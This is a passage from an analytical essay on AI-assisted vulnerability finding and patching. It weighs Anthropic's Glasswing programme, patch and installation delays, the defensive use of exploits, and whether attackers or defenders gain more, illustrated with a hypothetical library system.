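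Garrity compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which makes the programme look worse than it is. Most of those findings were still waiting for Anthropic, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But even on the dashboard's figures, seven of every eight reported flaws had no known patch.

Human work limits the pace at two points, reviewing the findings and fixing the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings by November, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that human review still limits how much the company can report. Maintainers then have to write the fixes. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

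Companies that repair their own code move faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. The customers had paid staff and didn't need to follow a disclosure process.

The new scanning service lets open-source projects receive reports before a human has checked them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes Garrity's objection that this moves the work of checking onto the maintainers Glasswing had promised to help. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic says on its *OSS Scanner* page that the service is for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The volunteer who maintains Bookdesk in her evenings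 may not be able to keep up with those reports. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet met its larger aim of reducing cyber risk enough.

### Why defenders need exploits

A working exploit can save a maintainer much of the work of checking a bug report. Suppose a volunteer maintainer receives 45 reports and each takes her two hours to investigate. If half are wrong, she wastes 45 of those 90 hours. When a report comes with an exploit, she can confirm it in minutes by running the exploit on a test copy of the software. An exploit also shows how serious a flaw is, which a crash often can't.

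Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks found another use for exploit writing. The model combined several apparently minor bugs into one serious exploit, so the companies could see which of those bugs to fix first. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The exploit could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

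Without such proof, people can disagree about which reports are false alarms. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, yet the curl project can have accepted at most 15 of the 34 reports it published. Curl may be a hard case, and the two figures also measure different things, because Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. If only a librarian at her own keyboard could trigger a bug in Bookdesk, a security firm might confirm that the bug is real, and the volunteer might reasonably decline to call it a vulnerability. An exploit that works from outside would settle the argument. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than its confirmation rate.

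Blocking exploit development therefore makes defenders who never intend to break into anything spend more time working out which reports matter.

### Automatic repair

AI could relieve the shortage of maintainers by writing the fixes as well. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws on their own. In the summer of 2024, one entry found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database, without human help. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, cites this as early evidence of a steady trend.

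Repairing one flaw in one program shows that automatic repair is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it works. A fix for the crash caused by long titles in Bookdesk must still accept the half-page title of a real pamphlet, and only someone who knows the catalogue might think to check that. Automatic fixes will probably work best in projects that already have good tests.

Guo and colleagues found plenty of research on using AI to write patches but none on using it to get patches installed. They also point out that installing patches is a dual-use skill, since an agent that can install fixes across a network could install malware the same way.

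### Installation times

Attackers can exploit flaws within days of a fix. In the PaperCut case, a campaign using apparently AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organisations four days after the flaws became public. This case was unusually fast, and the average delay could be much longer.

Installing fixes often takes much longer. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that the credit rating agency Moody's had found a typical delay of three months for vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. The "patched" column on Anthropic's dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have released, so it doesn't show how many people have installed them.

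If attackers start from the published fix, the time for which a system is exposed is roughly

exposure = time to install the fix − time to write an exploit

Suppose AI cuts the time to write an exploit for a newly patched Bookdesk flaw from 30 days to 4. A library that takes 471 days to update would be exposed for 467 days instead of 441, an increase of about 6%. A library that updates every two weeks, which used to be safe, would be exposed for 10 days. Faster exploits therefore make the biggest difference to libraries that already update fairly quickly. For the slow library, which was already exposed, the main change is that more people can write the exploit.

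This also means that a successful search by defenders can create risk. Each of the 629 patches gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

Defenders could respond by installing fixes faster, but hurried updates can break things. Guo and colleagues note that organisations have to test each patch and resolve conflicts with their other software, and the number of patches has grown. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained more than five times as many patches as usual. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. This was a routine update to software that detects attacks, not a patch for a vulnerability, but a rushed patch could fail in the same way.

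Some precautions work before a patch arrives. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. These also help against stolen passwords, which a patch to Bookdesk would not fix.

### Is one flaw enough?

How much an attacker gains from needing only one flaw depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. Suppose Bookdesk has 20 serious flaws and its maker's search has a 90% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). If a thief's search is just as good and independent of the maker's, the thief has about an 85% chance of finding at least one flaw that the maker missed. But if the two use similar models that find and miss the same flaws, the thief won't find any that the maker missed.

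Guo and colleagues hypothesize that, because AI output is partly random, attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program. Defenders could then spend far more on searching and still leave flaws for attackers to exploit.

Evidence from Glasswing suggests a good deal of overlap between the flaws Anthropic finds and those others find. By November, Anthropic's ledger listed about 1,650 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates, more than a fifth. Garrity takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, though Anthropic's own models may have reported some flaws twice. A clearer example is a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. VulnCheck says AISLE found and fixed it well before Anthropic reported it. Earlier tools also seem to have left little for Mythos Preview to find in curl.

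If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, the overlap helps defenders who fix what they find. It hurts those who don't, because an attacker may well find a flaw that has been reported to a maintainer but not fixed.

An attacker also often needs more than one flaw to reach anything valuable. On ExploitGym, the programs' standard defences stopped most of Mythos Preview's exploits. Guo and colleagues accept that such layered defences reduce the attacker's advantage, but expect organisations to take a long time to adopt them fully.

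### The short run and the long run

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short run because they can use an unreliable tool at once, while defenders have to test and deploy. They also think AI will change which attacks are profitable. An attack is worth making when

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack

Suppose a library's loan records are worth $500 to a thief who has a 50% chance of getting them. The expected gain is $250, so the thief would not pay an expert $5,000 for the job. In AISI's tests, successful attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. The cost may differ for a real library, but if it were close to $42, the library would be worth attacking.

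Meserole makes the same point about small water companies, clinics and local governments, which skilled attackers may once have ignored because they weren't worth the effort. Meserole is more hopeful than Guo and colleagues about what can be done, and argues that one of the best responses is to give defenders the new capabilities first. Glasswing did that, but it does little to help a clinic that has nobody to install updates.

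Anthropic also expects a dangerous period while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, but Garrity doubts the danger. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. This is some evidence against the more alarming predictions, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws first or because attackers used some without anyone noticing. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found for themselves.

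The best argument that defenders will gain more in the long run is that they can catch flaws before release. A flaw that never ships needs no patch, so attackers have no patch to study and libraries have none to install. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a year to Bookdesk. If a yearly search removes half of all the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at about ten. If it removes 90%, the number settles at about one. Attackers would have to work much harder to find each flaw, and some would give up. Guo and colleagues also expect AI to make formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has certain properties, cheaper.

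That future depends on defenders removing flaws at least as fast as new code adds them. AI now writes a lot of code, and in Wu and colleagues' tests, even the best model produced programs that were both working and secure only about a quarter of the time when the prompt didn't ask for security. Companies that scan everything before release can probably cope, but those that use AI to write more code without checking it could end up worse off than before.

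The gains are therefore likely to vary widely among defenders. Mozilla can search its own code, fix hundreds of flaws in one release and send the update to its users, so it may already be gaining more than its attackers. Attackers are probably gaining more than a hospital that needs over a year to install a fix. Old systems that nobody maintains may never benefit, even in the long run, because finding more of their flaws helps only attackers.
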